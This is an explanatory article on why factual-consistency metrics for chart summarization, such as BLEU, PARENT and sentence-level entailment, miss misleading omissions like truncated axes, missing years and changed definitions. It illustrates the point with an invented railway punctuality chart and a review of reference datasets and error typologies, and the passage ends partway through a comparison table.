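# Factual-consistency metrics for chart summarization and why they miss misleading omission

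## Chart summaries, factual consistency and misleading omission

A chart summary is a short text that says what a chart shows. Vision-language models, which take images and text as input and output text, now write many of these summaries, and other programs score them. Some scores measure factual consistency, the agreement between what a summary states and what the chart shows. Many papers call this faithfulness or factuality, and Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) treat the three terms as synonyms in *Do LVLMs Understand Charts?*

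A summary can agree with its chart in every sentence and still mislead. It may correctly report a rise but leave out that the axis starts just below the lowest value, that several years are missing, or that the definition of the measured quantity changed partway through. Misleading omission means leaving out something the chart or its notes disclose, so that true statements give a reader a false belief. Factual-consistency metrics score only what a summary states, so they can miss such omissions.

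### Who reads chart summaries, and why programs score them

In *Chart-to-Text*, Kantharaj, Leong and colleagues (2022) describe chart summarization as explaining a chart and summarizing its key takeaways in natural language. They expect it to help readers who would otherwise miss the point of a chart, authors who need text to go with one, and search engines that index documents by their words. Huang and colleagues add data analysts, business analysts and journalists, who base decisions and articles on their reading of charts.

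Blind readers have the most at stake because the text is all they get. Screen readers, which speak a page aloud, can't interpret a picture of a chart. All 30 blind readers surveyed by Lundgard and Satyanarayan (2021) in *Accessible Visualization via Natural Language Descriptions* reported encountering inaccessible charts, and their agreement that text descriptions matter to them averaged 6.83 out of 7. Sighted people use these texts too. *Text descriptions for data visualisations* (2023), a post on the UK government's accessibility blog, lists colour-blind readers who cannot match labels to a legend, people on slow connections whose chart never loads, and people who want to check that they understood the chart correctly. A summary without caveats is especially harmful to this last group, because it may confirm a mistake.

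The European Accessibility Act, in effect since June 2025, requires digital media providers to give charts and other images a text alternative for screen readers, known as alt text (Vannini, Locher and colleagues, 2026). Writing it by hand is slow, and newsrooms already have a heavy workload. In *Automated German Alt Text Generation for News Charts*, Vannini and colleagues tested whether a model could write it for charts from the Neue Zürcher Zeitung, a Swiss daily. They cite a count by WebAIM, an accessibility organisation, in which 55.5% of the million most-visited web pages still lacked alt text for images in 2025.

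At that volume nobody can check every summary against its chart, and developers who compare models or pick the best of several drafts want an immediate result, which an automatic score provides. The score also stands in for a check that some readers cannot make. Vannini and colleagues asked five visually impaired people to rate generated texts for 12 charts, and had to split completeness in two. The participants could judge perceived completeness, the impression that nothing important is missing, but a language model with access to the chart and its data judged actual completeness and correctness. Eliza and Rahman (2026), in *Chart-Supported or Model-Supplied?*, similarly point out that blind readers may be unable to verify factual errors on their own. Omissions are even harder to notice because a missing caveat leaves no trace in the text, whereas a wrong number may conflict with something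 the reader knows.

### An invented chart and two summaries

In a fictitious example, a bar chart shows the percentage of a railway's trains that were on time in each of six years. The bars are evenly spaced, and the vertical axis runs from 88 to 94. According to a footnote, trains up to 10 minutes late count as on time from 2022, while the limit was 5 minutes before.

| Year | Trains on time | Height of the bar above the 88% baseline |
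|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 89% | 1 |
| 2017 | 90% | 2 |
| 2018 | 90% | 2 |
| 2022 | 92% | 4 |
| 2023 | 92% | 4 |
| 2024 | 93% | 5 |

Summary A reports the data:

> Punctuality rose from 89% in 2016 to 93% in 2024. It fell in no year shown. The best of these years was 2024.

Summary B repeats those sentences and adds three caveats, statements that limit how a reader should take the chart:

> The axis starts at 88%, not zero. The years 2019 to 2021 are missing. In 2022, the definition of "on time" changed from up to 5 minutes late to up to 10.

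Any score for these summaries is a calculation from a published formula, not the result of an experiment.

### Four levels of content

Lundgard and Satyanarayan sorted 2,147 sentences that people had written about charts and arrived at four semantic levels, which much later work has adopted.

| Level | Content | Example for the train chart |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Construction: chart type, title, legend, axis labels and scales | "The vertical axis runs from 88% to 94%." |
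| L2 | Statistics: extremes, averages, comparisons between points | "The highest value is 93%, in 2024." |
| L3 | Patterns: overall trends and exceptions to them | "Punctuality climbs gradually, with its largest step after 2018." |
| L4 | Context from outside the chart | "Trains ran on time more often because fewer people travelled after the pandemic." |

Software can produce L1 and L2 sentences from the chart's specification and data. L3 sentences require perception, by a person or perhaps a machine, and L4 sentences require knowledge of the world. In Eliza and Rahman's stock-price example, noticing a sharp decline in 2008 is L3, and linking it to the financial crisis is L4. The L4 sentence about the railway might be true of some real network, but nothing in the chart supports it.

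Summary A stays within L2 and L3. In Summary B, the caveat about the axis belongs to L1. The caveat about the missing years does too, if a gap in the axis labels counts as part of the chart's construction. The caveat about the changed definition does not clearly fit any level. Lundgard and Satyanarayan do not list footnotes among the elements of L1, but the footnote is on the chart, so reporting it does not require the outside knowledge that characterizes L4.

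Summary writers often skip L1 altogether. Kantharaj and colleagues classified the sentences in 100 chart summaries from Statista, a statistics portal, and 100 from the Pew Research Center, where professional editors write the descriptions. Sentences about the visual encoding made up 32% of the Statista text and just under 1% of the Pew text. A model trained on the Pew summaries therefore gets almost no examples of sentences about axes.

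Readers give some support to this habit. Most of the 30 blind and 90 sighted people in Lundgard and Satyanarayan's ranking test put L1 at the bottom for usefulness. But blind readers also ranked it first 101 times out of 450, and sighted readers 87 times. Comments from blind participants help explain the split. They found a description that only lists axes and colours nearly useless, but valued the same facts next to trends and statistics. The axis caveat in B works the same way, since knowing that the axis starts at 88% means little until one knows what the bars show.

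### Entailment, precision and recall

Factual-consistency checks commonly test whether the evidence, here a chart or table, entails a sentence, meaning that it makes the sentence true. Huang and colleagues treat this as a yes-or-no decision for each sentence. The train chart entails that punctuality rose from 89% in 2016 to 93% in 2024, but not that it rose every year, because it was the same in 2017 and 2018.

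Matching numbers is a cruder check. Eliza and Rahman accepted a number if it was within 0.5 or 2% of a reference value, whichever margin was wider, and they warn that a match does not verify the category, the relationship or the interpretation. On the train chart, 2% is almost two percentage points, about half the total rise. A summary that put 2024 at 94.5%, which is above the top of the axis, would pass.

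Two ratios separate being right from being complete:

- precision = correct statements in the summary ÷ all statements in the summary
- recall = required statements that the summary contains ÷ all required statements

The chart supports all three statements in Summary A, so its precision is 3/3, or 100%. Summary B's precision is 6/6, also 100%. To measure recall, someone must first list the statements a summary should include. If the list contains the six statements in B, A's recall is 50% and B's is 100%. If it contains only the three statements in A, both summaries have a recall of 100%.

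Sentence-by-sentence entailment is a form of precision. If every sentence in a text is true, deleting one cannot lower the score, so a writer can turn B into A by removing its caveats without lowering the score. In the extreme case, Huang and colleagues note, a caption-correction system could reach a 0% error rate by deleting every word. They therefore ask for corrections with as few edits as possible, which protects the content of an existing caption but cannot add a missing caveat.

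Metrics also differ in what they compare a summary with. Reference-based metrics compare it with a reference summary that is accepted as good, and the older ones count the words or phrases the two share. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *ChartFI* that "A outperforms B" and "B outperforms A" can both score well on such a count, although they contradict each other. Reference-free metrics need only the chart and the generated summary. Krichene, Piccinno and colleagues (2024) favour them in *Faithful Chart Summarization with ChaTS-Pi* because references taken from the web often contain claims that the chart cannot support, and because comparison with a reference penalizes differences of style and correct statements that the reference lacks.

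Their case is strong for errors, but dropping the reference makes omissions harder to detect, because a good reference also serves as a list of required statements. A poor reference would not help. If the reference for the train chart resembled Summary A, a metric that counts shared words could score Summary B lower for its three extra sentences.

### How far the bars exaggerate

The train chart has a truncated axis, meaning its value axis does not start at zero, which makes differences between bars look larger than they are. Edward Tufte, who wrote *The Visual Display of Quantitative Information* (1983), proposed measuring such distortion with the lie factor. This is the size of the effect in the graphic divided by the size of the effect in the data, with both expressed as percentage changes. His principle, quoted in datavis.ca's *The Lie Factor*, is that the physical size of a number on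 the page should be proportional to the quantity.

In the train chart, the last bar is five times as tall as the first, an increase of 400%, while the data rise by 4.5%, from 89 to 93. The lie factor, which is the ratio of these two increases, is therefore about 89. For a first value *v*, a later value *w* and a baseline *c*, the bars grow by (*w* − *v*)/(*v* − *c*) and the data by (*w* − *v*)/*v*, so the lie factor is *v*/(*v* − *c*), here 89/(89 − 88). It doesn't depend on the later value. It is 1 when the baseline is zero and grows as the baseline approaches the first value.

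*Bar charts*, the Government Analysis Function's advice page for UK civil servants, reproduces a Fox News graphic of enrolment in Obamacare, the American health insurance scheme. The graphic compares 6 million people enrolled with a goal of 7.066 million, on an axis starting at 5.4 million. The formula gives a lie factor of 6/0.6, or 10.

Lebedev (2001), in *Computing Lie Factor by Dividing Percentages*, argues that Tufte should have divided the growth ratios themselves. In Tufte's own example, a newspaper graphic shows a fuel standard rising from 18 to 27.5 miles per gallon with a line that grows from 0.6 to 5.3 inches. Tufte gets a lie factor of 14.8 and Lebedev gets 5.78. A reader replied to Lebedev that Tufte was entitled to define the effect as a percentage change. For the train chart, Lebedev's method gives 5 divided by 1.045, or about 4.8. Tufte's figure for the same chart is larger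 mostly because the change in the data is small, and it should not be read as the degree to which anybody is deceived.

Not every truncated axis is a fault. Nightingale's *The Lie Factor and the Baseline Paradox* points out that a designer who applies the lie factor rigidly can't truncate an axis even to show a relevant change that would otherwise be barely visible. It also quotes Tufte's own advice to give a time series a baseline that shows the data. The rule is stricter for bars because their length represents the value, and the UK's Office for National Statistics says in *Bar chart* that the axis of a bar chart should always start from zero. One could still partly defend the railway's designer, because late trains fell from 11% to 7%, a drop of more than a third, and a passenger may care about that more than about the 4.5%. That defence works only if the two percentages measure the same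 thing.

### Why Summary A is true and still misleads

Each sentence of A is consistent with the chart. The value for 2024 is higher than for 2016, no bar is lower than the one before it, and none is higher than the final one. But a reader who sees only A will probably conclude that the trains became steadily more punctual over nine years, which the chart, read with its footnote, does not support.

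*What's Left Unsaid?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a gap of this kind to define misleading omission in news previews, the headline and picture that social media show for an article. A language model writes down what a reader would gather from the preview alone, and then from the full article. If the difference substantially changes the perceived nature or implications of the event, the preview counts as misleading, even if all its facts are right. For a chart, the summary replaces the preview, and the chart with its notes replaces the article. "Substantially" leaves room for dispute, but some such threshold is necessary because not every omission misleads readers. Summary A, for example, also leaves out the value for 2017, which is harmless.

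The omission of the truncated axis concerns how the chart is drawn. A truncated axis is a misleader, a design feature that distorts how people read the data. Summary A gives the values 89% and 93%, which a careful reader can compare with the bars, but it doesn't warn that the bars exaggerate the difference. Reading the values from a table removes the distortion. Tonglet, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2025) found in *Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations* that models answered questions about misleading charts better from an extracted table than from the image. A blind reader who never sees the bars also avoids the distortion, so the omission need not harm every reader.

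The missing years are a gap in the data. Because the bars are evenly spaced, the four years from 2018 to 2022 take up no more room than the single year from 2016 to 2017. Punctuality could have dropped to 75% in 2020 or reached 96%, and the chart would be consistent with either. "It fell in no year shown" is true because of the word "shown", which a hurried reader will skip. A table does not fix this, since it has no rows for those years either.

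The new definition changes what the numbers mean. If four or more trains in every hundred ran between 5 and 10 minutes late in 2024, the old rule would give 89% or less for that year, and the improvement since 2016 would disappear. Two of the four points of increase came between 2018 and 2022, a period that includes both the gap and the rule change. Omitting the change in definition comes closest to making A false, since a strict reader could object that "punctuality rose" compares two different quantities. A check against the plotted values would still find 89 and 93 in the right years and pass the sentence.

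Typologies from news research only partly fit these cases. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) sorts omissions in news into eight types, including comparative omission, which excludes data for comparison, and contextual omission, which leaves out background. The missing years resemble comparative omission, and the changed definition resembles contextual omission. None of the eight types covers the axis, which concerns how a chart represents numbers.

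Omissions are hard to detect even with the full context. Li and colleagues gave models both the preview and the article. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, recognised 95% of the harmless previews but only 42% of the misleading ones. A 235-billion-parameter model from the same family recognised 76% of the misleading ones. The labels came from two other language models, and the benchmark kept only previews on which they agreed, so doubtful cases may well be harder. The task also gets harder with less context. *RCMN* (2026), a study of misleading messages in public debate, reports that models given a claim and brief context could often infer how readers would probably interpret a message, but were much less reliable at identifying how it misled, particularly when that depended on omitted information. With a chart, it is at least clear where to look, because the caveats missing from A are all on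 the axes or in the footnote.

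## Chart-to-Text and its successors: reference summaries and word overlap

A metric that compares a generated summary with a reference can reward a caveat only if the reference contains it. References usually come from large datasets, and much of their text originally accompanied charts on websites or in research papers. *SciCap* (Hsu, Giles and Huang, 2021) contains figures and captions from arXiv papers. Kantharaj and colleagues built Chart-to-Text from the websites of Statista and Pew. *ChartSumm* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2023) combines Statista with Knoema, another statistics portal. For *VisText*, Tang, Boggust and Satyanarayan (2023) redrew Statista charts and paid crowdworkers to write about them.

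| Dataset | Size | Source of the charts | Source of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciCap | 133,543 graph plots | Computer science and machine learning papers, 2010 to 2020 | The papers' authors |
| Chart-to-Text | 44,096 charts | 34,811 from Statista, 9,285 from Pew | Statista's writers, Pew's editors |
| ChartSumm | 84,363 charts | 43,179 from Knoema, 41,184 from Statista | Knoema's software, Statista's writers |
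| VisText | 12,441 charts with captions | Statista tables, redrawn | Templates for the axes, crowdworkers for the rest |

The models that these teams trained, such as T5 and BART, are now mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use the teams' datasets. *Are Large Vision Language Models up to the Challenge of Chart Comprehension* (2024) evaluated newer models on VisText and on all 6,615 test charts of Chart-to-Text. The SciCap team has run a captioning challenge every year since 2023, first on an enlarged version of SciCap with 476,389 figures from eight fields (Huang, Rossi and colleagues, *Five Years of SciCap*, 2025). The 2025 round used LaMP-Cap, which the team made from the enlarged version.

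### Statista and Pew

For the Statista half of Chart-to-Text, Kantharaj and colleagues crawled public pages in December 2020 and saved each chart's image, data table, title, labels and adjacent text. They kept only the first part of the text, up to the next heading, because the rest often contained background such as a company's history. The remaining text averages about two and a half sentences. Obeid and Hoque (2020), who had built a smaller Statista dataset, observed that such texts usually begin with the chart's subject and then describe and compare its salient points. One printed example, on Singapore's imports in 2019, gives only the largest and second-largest categories and their values.

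Pew was harder to process because only 143 of its charts came with a data table and many paragraphs in its articles do not refer explicitly to a chart. The team therefore took up to 11 paragraphs from around each chart and applied an automatic rule. Among other conditions, the rule accepts a paragraph only if every number in it also appears on the chart. In a test on 95 charts, it found 21% of the relevant paragraphs and accepted no irrelevant ones. Crowdworkers judged the paragraphs that the rule did not accept.

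Both steps tend to remove caveats. A paragraph with the sentence "The years 2019 to 2021 are missing" fails the automatic rule, because neither year appears on the train chart. It would then go to the crowdworkers, whose instructions classed background information as irrelevant and gave "past results, methodology, historical information" as examples. A paragraph about the railway's new definition of "on time" is about methodology, so a conscientious worker could well have rejected it, even though the chart has a footnote about it. The instructions were sensibly meant to keep out claims that nobody could check against the chart.

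The data format adds to the problem. Each record holds an image, a summary, a table where one exists, and metadata consisting of the title, chart type and axis labels. No field records the range of an axis or the text of a footnote. The model with the highest BLEU score on Statista used only the table and the title, which did not show whether an axis was truncated or a definition had changed. At most, they showed that the years jump from 2018 to 2022. Models that used text recognition on the image were more likely to pick up footnotes, if the image included them.

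Kantharaj and colleagues counted chart types, topics and kinds of sentence, but not truncated axes, gaps or footnotes. Bar charts, for which a truncated axis matters most, make up almost nine-tenths of the Statista charts and about two-thirds of the Pew charts. In both sources, half or slightly more of the sampled sentences report statistics and comparisons. Trends account for 30% of the sentences in Pew's sample and 9% in Statista's. Pew's texts have almost no sentences about axes, so few of its references are likely to mention a truncated one. Statista's texts have a larger share of sentences about visual encoding, but this is only limited evidence that they mention truncation, since a sentence can introduce what a chart plots without giving the axis range.

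### Research papers and machine-written text

Researchers wrote SciCap's captions for readers who had the whole paper. About 70% of the graph plots have one-sentence captions. The SciCap team later found that roughly three-quarters of the words in captions also occur in the figure itself or in the paragraphs that mention it. An author can therefore explain a changed definition in the paper and leave it out of the caption without misleading anyone who reads both. A dataset with only images and captions omits that explanation.

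Hsu and colleagues then simplified the captions to make them easier for models to learn. They replaced every number with a placeholder, and in a more heavily processed version did the same with equations and with any text in brackets. One of their three collections keeps only the first sentence of each caption. Suppose the train chart had this caption:

> Punctuality of trains, 2016 to 2024 (axis starts at 88%). From 2022, trains up to 10 minutes late count as on time.

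Keeping only the first sentence removes the new definition, and replacing the bracketed text removes the axis caveat. The years also become placeholders, so the reference contains little more than "punctuality of trains", and a model trained on such text learns to write titles.

Slightly more than half of the references in ChartSumm are machine-written. Knoema's "digital data assistant" produces a short description of each statistic, and Rahman and colleagues collected these for 43,179 line charts. Comparing a model's summary with one of these descriptions measures how closely one program's output resembles another's. The models in the ChartSumm experiments received the title, the table and the labels, so they too had no information about where an axis began.

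### Axis ranges in VisText

VisText is the only one of the four datasets whose references routinely include axis ranges. Tang and colleagues split each caption into two parts. A program uses templates to write the part that describes the chart's construction (level L1), which gives the chart type, the title, and the name and scale of each axis. In their example about coronavirus cases in Japan, this part gives the vertical axis "a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 150,000". Some captions lack the scale because the program drops it at random to vary the text.

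The axis ranges stated in the captions may also be inaccurate, because the template apparently uses the lowest and highest labelled marks instead of the actual ends of the axis. Crowdworkers wrote the second half of each caption, and for the Japanese chart that half mentions approximately 160,000 patients, more than the stated axis maximum. If an axis began slightly below its first label, the caption would be slightly wrong about where the bars start.

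A more serious limit is that truncated axes may be rare in the redrawn charts. Tang and colleagues don't state a rule for where axes start, but their appendix prints scene graphs (text listings of a chart's elements) for nine charts. Eight list a value axis that includes zero, and the ninth breaks off before the values. One of the eight shows the average age at widowhood in the Netherlands on an axis from 0 to 80, although the ages lie between about 72 and 74 in the years listed. If the nine are typical, a model trained on VisText learns to report that an axis starts at zero, but the training data contain few examples of axes that don't.

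Building the dataset can also introduce gaps. When a table had more than 500 rows, Tang and colleagues randomly sampled its rows, which they acknowledge may make a trend more or less noticeable. The templates don't mention this sampling, and the crowdworkers described the chart they were shown.

The instructions discouraged crowdworkers from describing axes. They asked for trends and patterns, without repeated template text or background knowledge, and one example of a wrong answer was a sentence giving an axis's range. In a sample of 230 of the crowdworkers' captions, only 2.4% of the statements concerned how the chart was constructed. Tang and colleagues also discarded charts that were hard to read and filtered out captions that called a chart unclear or illegible. This was reasonable for a dataset of clean examples, but it removed the remarks in which a crowdworker would come closest to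 warning about a chart.

### BLEU, BLEURT and PARENT

BLEU comes from machine translation. It calculates what share of the generated text's words also occur in the reference, and does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. A repeated word counts only as often as the reference contains it. With *p*₁ to *p*₄ for the four shares,

BLEU = *BP* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

where *BP* is a penalty for brevity. It equals 1 if the generated text is at least as long as the reference, and e^(1 − *r*/*c*) otherwise, for a reference of *r* words and a generated text of *c* words.

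BLEURT is a trained language model that scores how fluent a generated text is and how well it conveys the reference's meaning. It can give a high score to a paraphrase that BLEU would score low.

PARENT compares a summary with the data table as well as the reference. A word or sequence of words counts towards precision if it occurs in the reference or if the table supports it, so a summary can earn credit for a correct value that the reference omits. PARENT combines precision with recall, which measures how much of the table, and of the reference's table-supported content, the summary covers.

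Kantharaj and colleagues also measured content selection, which compares the table records mentioned in a generated summary with those mentioned in the reference. This comes closer to testing completeness than BLEU, but the reference still determines which records matter, and the measure doesn't check whether a summary mentions a truncated axis, because that isn't a table record.

The results for a T5 model that Rahman and colleagues trained on Knoema's text show how much these scores depend on the style of the reference. The model's BLEU score was 50.7 out of 100 on Knoema's charts and 10.1 on Statista's. Its summaries of Statista's charts may have been worse, because it had never trained on Statista's bar charts, but it had also learned Knoema's house style rather than Statista's. In VisText, where BLEU runs from 0 to 1, the main models reached about 0.43 on the template sentences and about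 0.07 on the crowdworkers' sentences. Template sentences are easier to match word for word because they follow a formula, whereas two people describing the same trend seldom choose the same words.

### Summary A as the reference

Suppose the reference for the train chart is Summary A, which is much like a typical Statista text. The following scores are calculated from the formulas and are not experimental results. They treat a number with its percent sign as one word and ignore punctuation and capitalization; other conventions would change the scores slightly.

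Summary A has 23 words. Summary B has the same 23 words plus 32 words of caveats, for a total of 55. With A as the reference, A scores 1. The shares of B's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that match A are 23/55, 22/54, 21/53 and 20/52, and no brevity penalty applies, so B's BLEU score is 0.40. Adding three true and important caveats lowers the score by 60%.

Replacing them with any other 32 words would also give 0.40, even if the new words repeated the title or described a made-up strike, because the first 23 words already match everything in the reference that a summary can match.

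With B as the reference, BLEU ranks the two correctly: B scores 1, and A scores e^(1 − 55/23), or 0.25, although all its words match. But the penalty on A depends only on length, so adding 32 words that match nothing in B would raise A's score from 0.25 to 0.40. BLEU therefore can't reliably test whether a summary includes the caveats, even when the reference contains all of them.

PARENT barely helps. Its simplest version counts a word as supported if it occurs in the table. Of the 32 words in B's caveats, only "2022", "on" and "time" appear in the train chart's table, which raises the share of accepted single words from 23/55 to 26/55. The table has no entry for 88%, the missing years or the 10-minute limit. BLEURT's score comes from a trained network and can't be worked out by hand, but the network receives only the two texts, which don't indicate that the caveats are on the chart.

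Models also learn from these references. A model trained on summaries like A is more likely to produce similar ones, and a high overlap score is then taken as evidence that it has learned the task. If the references leave something out, the model tends to leave it out too, and the overlap score doesn't penalize the omission.

### How well the scores agree with people

Krichene and colleagues compared the three metrics with human ratings on 60 Statista charts from Chart-to-Text. Ten volunteers from their institution, who were not co-authors, marked whether the chart supported each sentence. One volunteer rated each summary, and a summary failed if any sentence lacked support. The table gives the correlation of each metric with these verdicts, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. An asterisk marks a value that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time.

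| Summaries rated | BLEURT | BLEU | PARENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statista's own references | 0.17 | undefined | 0.24 |
| Written by PaLM-2, a Google language model | 0.22 | 0.15 | −0.30* |
| Best of ten PaLM-2 drafts, chosen with the original table | 0.26 | 0.34* | 0.28* |
| Best of ten PaLM-2 drafts, chosen with a table read from the image | 0.46* | 0.27 | 0.24 |

The value for BLEU on the references is undefined, presumably because every reference matches itself perfectly, so the score never varies. The correlation for PARENT changes sign between the second and third rows, so among the plain PaLM-2 summaries a higher PARENT score went with more failures. Krichene and colleagues' metric, ChaTS-Critic, correlated more strongly with the raters in every row.

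With only 60 charts, a correlation of 0.25 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 0.47, so the table can't establish which of the three metrics is best. The last row seems to be based on only about 40 summaries, judging by the probabilities printed with it. One of those probabilities, 0.97 for BLEU, is probably a misprint for 0.097. The correlations also overstate how well the metrics perform, because Krichene and colleagues chose the cut-off between good and bad summaries that suited each metric, and found that moving it by 0.1 reduced the correlation dramatically.

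SciCap's organisers similarly found from experience that BLEU and ROUGE, a related overlap score, did not reliably track human judgments of captions, according to Huang and colleagues' review. In the 2025 challenge, the teams' systems successfully imitated the authors' style by the automatic scores, but this often made the captions seem worse to human judges.

None of this measures omission directly. Summaries A and B would both pass such a rating, so a metric could match the ratings perfectly without distinguishing between them.

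### References that add too much and leave too much out

Krichene and colleagues' raters judged that an average of 1.0 of the 2.5 sentences in each human-written reference summary lacked support in the chart. For PaLM-2's summaries, the average was 1.1 of 4.3 sentences. The references therefore had a larger share of unsupported sentences, 40% compared with about 25%.

That is far more than the 11% of sentences that Kantharaj and colleagues classed as contextual in their Statista sample. The two counts measure different things. A sentence with a percentage in it counts as statistical even if the percentage comes from elsewhere on the web page and a rater would not find it on the chart. The samples were also small, at 60 and 100 charts.

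Krichene and colleagues also complain that automatically collected references sometimes stress certain aspects of a chart and miss critical insights, but they don't report how often this happens. Carberry and colleagues (2006), cited by Kantharaj and colleagues, had earlier found that chart authors often failed to convey their charts' key insights in the captions. When PhD students rated the usefulness of author-written captions in SciCap, they judged more than half unhelpful. Professional editors later preferred captions by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, to the author-written ones. When a generated text is better than its reference, an overlap score can fall as the text improves.

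Removing unsupported sentences from the references would stop models from learning to invent context, but it wouldn't add missing caveats and can remove existing ones, as the Pew instructions show. Someone would still have to go through the charts and write down what a fair summary should disclose.

The people who checked summaries by hand for these datasets did not do that either. Kantharaj and colleagues asked annotators which of two summaries was more factually correct, more coherent and more fluent, but not whether either had left out something important. In 13% of comparisons, the annotators found a summary by the researchers' best model more factually correct than the reference. Tang and colleagues sorted their model's mistakes into six categories, from wrong values to repetition, but had no category for omission.

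## CHOCOLATE: the errors that annotators mark in chart captions

In 2023, Huang and colleagues collected CHOCOLATE (short for "Captions Have Often ChOsen Lies About The Evidence"), another set of human judgments for testing metrics. Annotators marked the errors in each sentence of machine-written captions. Huang and colleagues then used the marks to compare metrics, including their own ChartVE, a model that checks each sentence against the chart image.

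### Seven types of error

Huang and colleagues illustrate all seven types with one Pew chart. It shows what share of eligible Americans in each ethnic group said they had voted in each midterm election from 1986 to 2014.

| Type | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Value | A number | "Asians have a turnout rate of 20.4% in 1990." |
| Label | A name, category or other text from the chart | "Asians have the highest turnout rates across the years." |
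| Trend | The direction of a change or comparison | "From 1986-2014, the turnout rates are increasing overall." |
| Magnitude | The size or steadiness of a change | "From 1986-2014, the turnout rates are sharply decreasing overall." |
| Out-of-context | Something in the sentence is not on the chart | "Vietnamese have the highest turnout rates among Asians." |
| Nonsense | The sentence is incomplete or incoherent | "From 1986-2014," followed by stray separator symbols |
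| Grammatical | The grammar | "The turnout rates are decrease overall." |

Six of CHOCOLATE's seven error types bear on whether a caption is factual. The seventh, grammatical error, counts only as a sign of poor fluency. All seven describe faults in words that the caption contains, because Huang and colleagues made the list by reading about 50 generated captions, grouping the mistakes they found, and drawing on earlier work such as Chart-to-Text and VisText. This is a sensible way to find errors in sentences, but it is unlikely to identify sentences that a caption should have included.

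### The annotation study

Six systems each captioned 100 charts from VisText and 100 from Pew. ChartT5, MatCha and UniChart are small models trained on charts. In the fourth system, a model called DePlot turned the chart image into a table, which GPT-4 then described. OpenAI's GPT-4V and Google's Bard worked directly from the image. Huang and colleagues discarded invalid outputs, such as empty text, which left 1,187 captions with 5,323 sentences in total.

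Seven crowdworkers who had passed qualification tests marked the errors. They found at least one factual error in 82.06% of the captions and in 52% of the sentences. Their agreement on whether a sentence matched its chart had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.63, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This figure doesn't measure how often they agreed on the type of error, which would be useful to know for a type as vague as magnitude.

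| System | VisText: captions with an error | VisText: sentences with an error | Pew: captions with an error | Pew: sentences with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartT5 | 83% | 74% | 93% | 92% |
| MatCha | 67% | 61% | 98% | 83% |
| UniChart | 48% | 43% | 97% | 79% |
| DePlot + GPT-4 | 90% | 51% | 83% | 45% |
| Bard | 99% | 70% | 94% | 43% |
| GPT-4V | 83% | 37% | 50% | 18% |

These rates come from 2023 models and are weak evidence about current ones. Wang and colleagues test newer models in ChartFI-Bench, which measures coverage and insight as well as faithfulness.

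Models also compare differently depending on whether errors are counted by sentence or by caption. On VisText, GPT-4V had a lower error rate than UniChart per sentence but a much higher one per caption, because it wrote 5.7 sentences per caption and UniChart only 1.6. If one error fails a whole caption, every added sentence, even a caveat, makes failure more likely. Suppose each sentence has an 18% chance of error, GPT-4V's rate on Pew, and errors occur independently. A three-sentence summary, the length of Summary A, would then contain an error 46% of the time, and a six-sentence summary, the length of Summary B, 71% of the time. The errors in the study tended to cluster in the same captions, so the real difference would be smaller, but a developer who wants a low error rate would still have a reason to prefer short summaries.

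GPT-4V and Bard did better on Pew's charts, which often print the values, while the three small models did better on VisText's simpler charts. Huang and colleagues suspect that the large models are good at using printed numbers and the small ones at reading values off the axis. If the train chart printed 89% and 93% above its bars, a system could copy both figures without using the axis, so its accuracy wouldn't show that it had identified where the axis starts.

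Huang and colleagues also examined 30 captions per system and dataset to find out how often each kind of statement was wrong when it appeared. The totals below combine their counts across all six systems and both datasets.

| Sentences that mention | Number | Number with a wrong mention | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A value | 534 | 220 | 41% |
| A label | 547 | 199 | 36% |
| A trend | 224 | 59 | 26% |
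| A magnitude | 60 | 16 | 27% |

Magnitude errors look rare in the overall results mainly because few captions describe magnitudes. The same method can't produce a rate for omitted caveats because it divides by the number of sentences that mention something. That rate would require a count of the charts that have a caveat to report, which the study did not include.

### The notes on the Pew chart

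According to the notes on the Pew chart in the typology, data for non-Hispanic Asians were not available for 1986, and the turnout estimates are based on voters' own reports. Leaving both notes out of a caption does not count as an error under any of the seven types.

In the magnitude example, Huang and colleagues mark only the word "sharply" as wrong. Without it, the sentence states that turnout rates decreased overall from 1986 to 2014, and an annotator would presumably accept it. Yet the chart has no 1986 figure for Asians, and its percentages come from people's survey answers, not official ballot counts.

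Pew's own text leaves out the same caveats. The chart comes from Pew Research Center's *Key facts about Latinos in the 2018 midterm elections* (2018), which reports that Latino turnout fell to a record low of 27.0% in 2014 and that white and Asian turnout also reached record lows. The article does not mention the self-reports or the missing year, so readers do not learn that the Asian record covers one election fewer. Both notes appear on the chart, but the alt text only repeats the chart's title, so a blind reader gets neither. The harm is probably small for most purposes, though the note on self-reports matters to anyone who wants to compare the 27.0% with an official count.

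Even an annotator who noticed such an omission would have had nowhere to record it, because errors are listed by sentence and there is no sentence for an omitted caveat. Each record in the project's code repository, *CHOCOLATE*, holds a list of sentences and a list of the errors in each one.

Under the same definitions, Summaries A and B of the train chart both have an error rate of 0% if the annotator reads the footnote and accepts that the gap in the years is visible. This result comes from applying the published typology to the two summaries, not from an experiment.

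### Other lists of errors

Tang and colleagues coded the errors in 176 captions written by one of their VisText models. They give three different totals for the statements in these captions: 375, 395 and 512. The totals seem to differ because 395 includes 20 nonsensical statements that 375 leaves out, and 512 also includes 117 repetitions. Subtracting the 134 statements with other errors from 375 leaves 241, the number of statements they call accurate. If this explanation is right, 47% of all statements were accurate, or 64% of those that made sense and were not repetitions.

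A later typology, from *ChartInsighter* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), covers line charts of data over time. The researchers had four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3, summarize 20 charts from each chart's data table and plotting code. They found 199 errors in 1,083 sentences and sorted them into ten types. The table below matches the three lists as closely as their definitions allow.

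| What is wrong | CHOCOLATE | VisText, number of statements | ChartInsighter, share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number | Value | Value, 12 | Numerical value, 3.0% |
| A category, date or extreme point | Label | Identity, 86 | Extremum, 12.6%; range, 4.0% |
| The direction or pattern of a trend | Trend | Direction, 32 | Trend direction, 22.1%; multidimensional trend, 10.0%; cyclicality, 3.5% |
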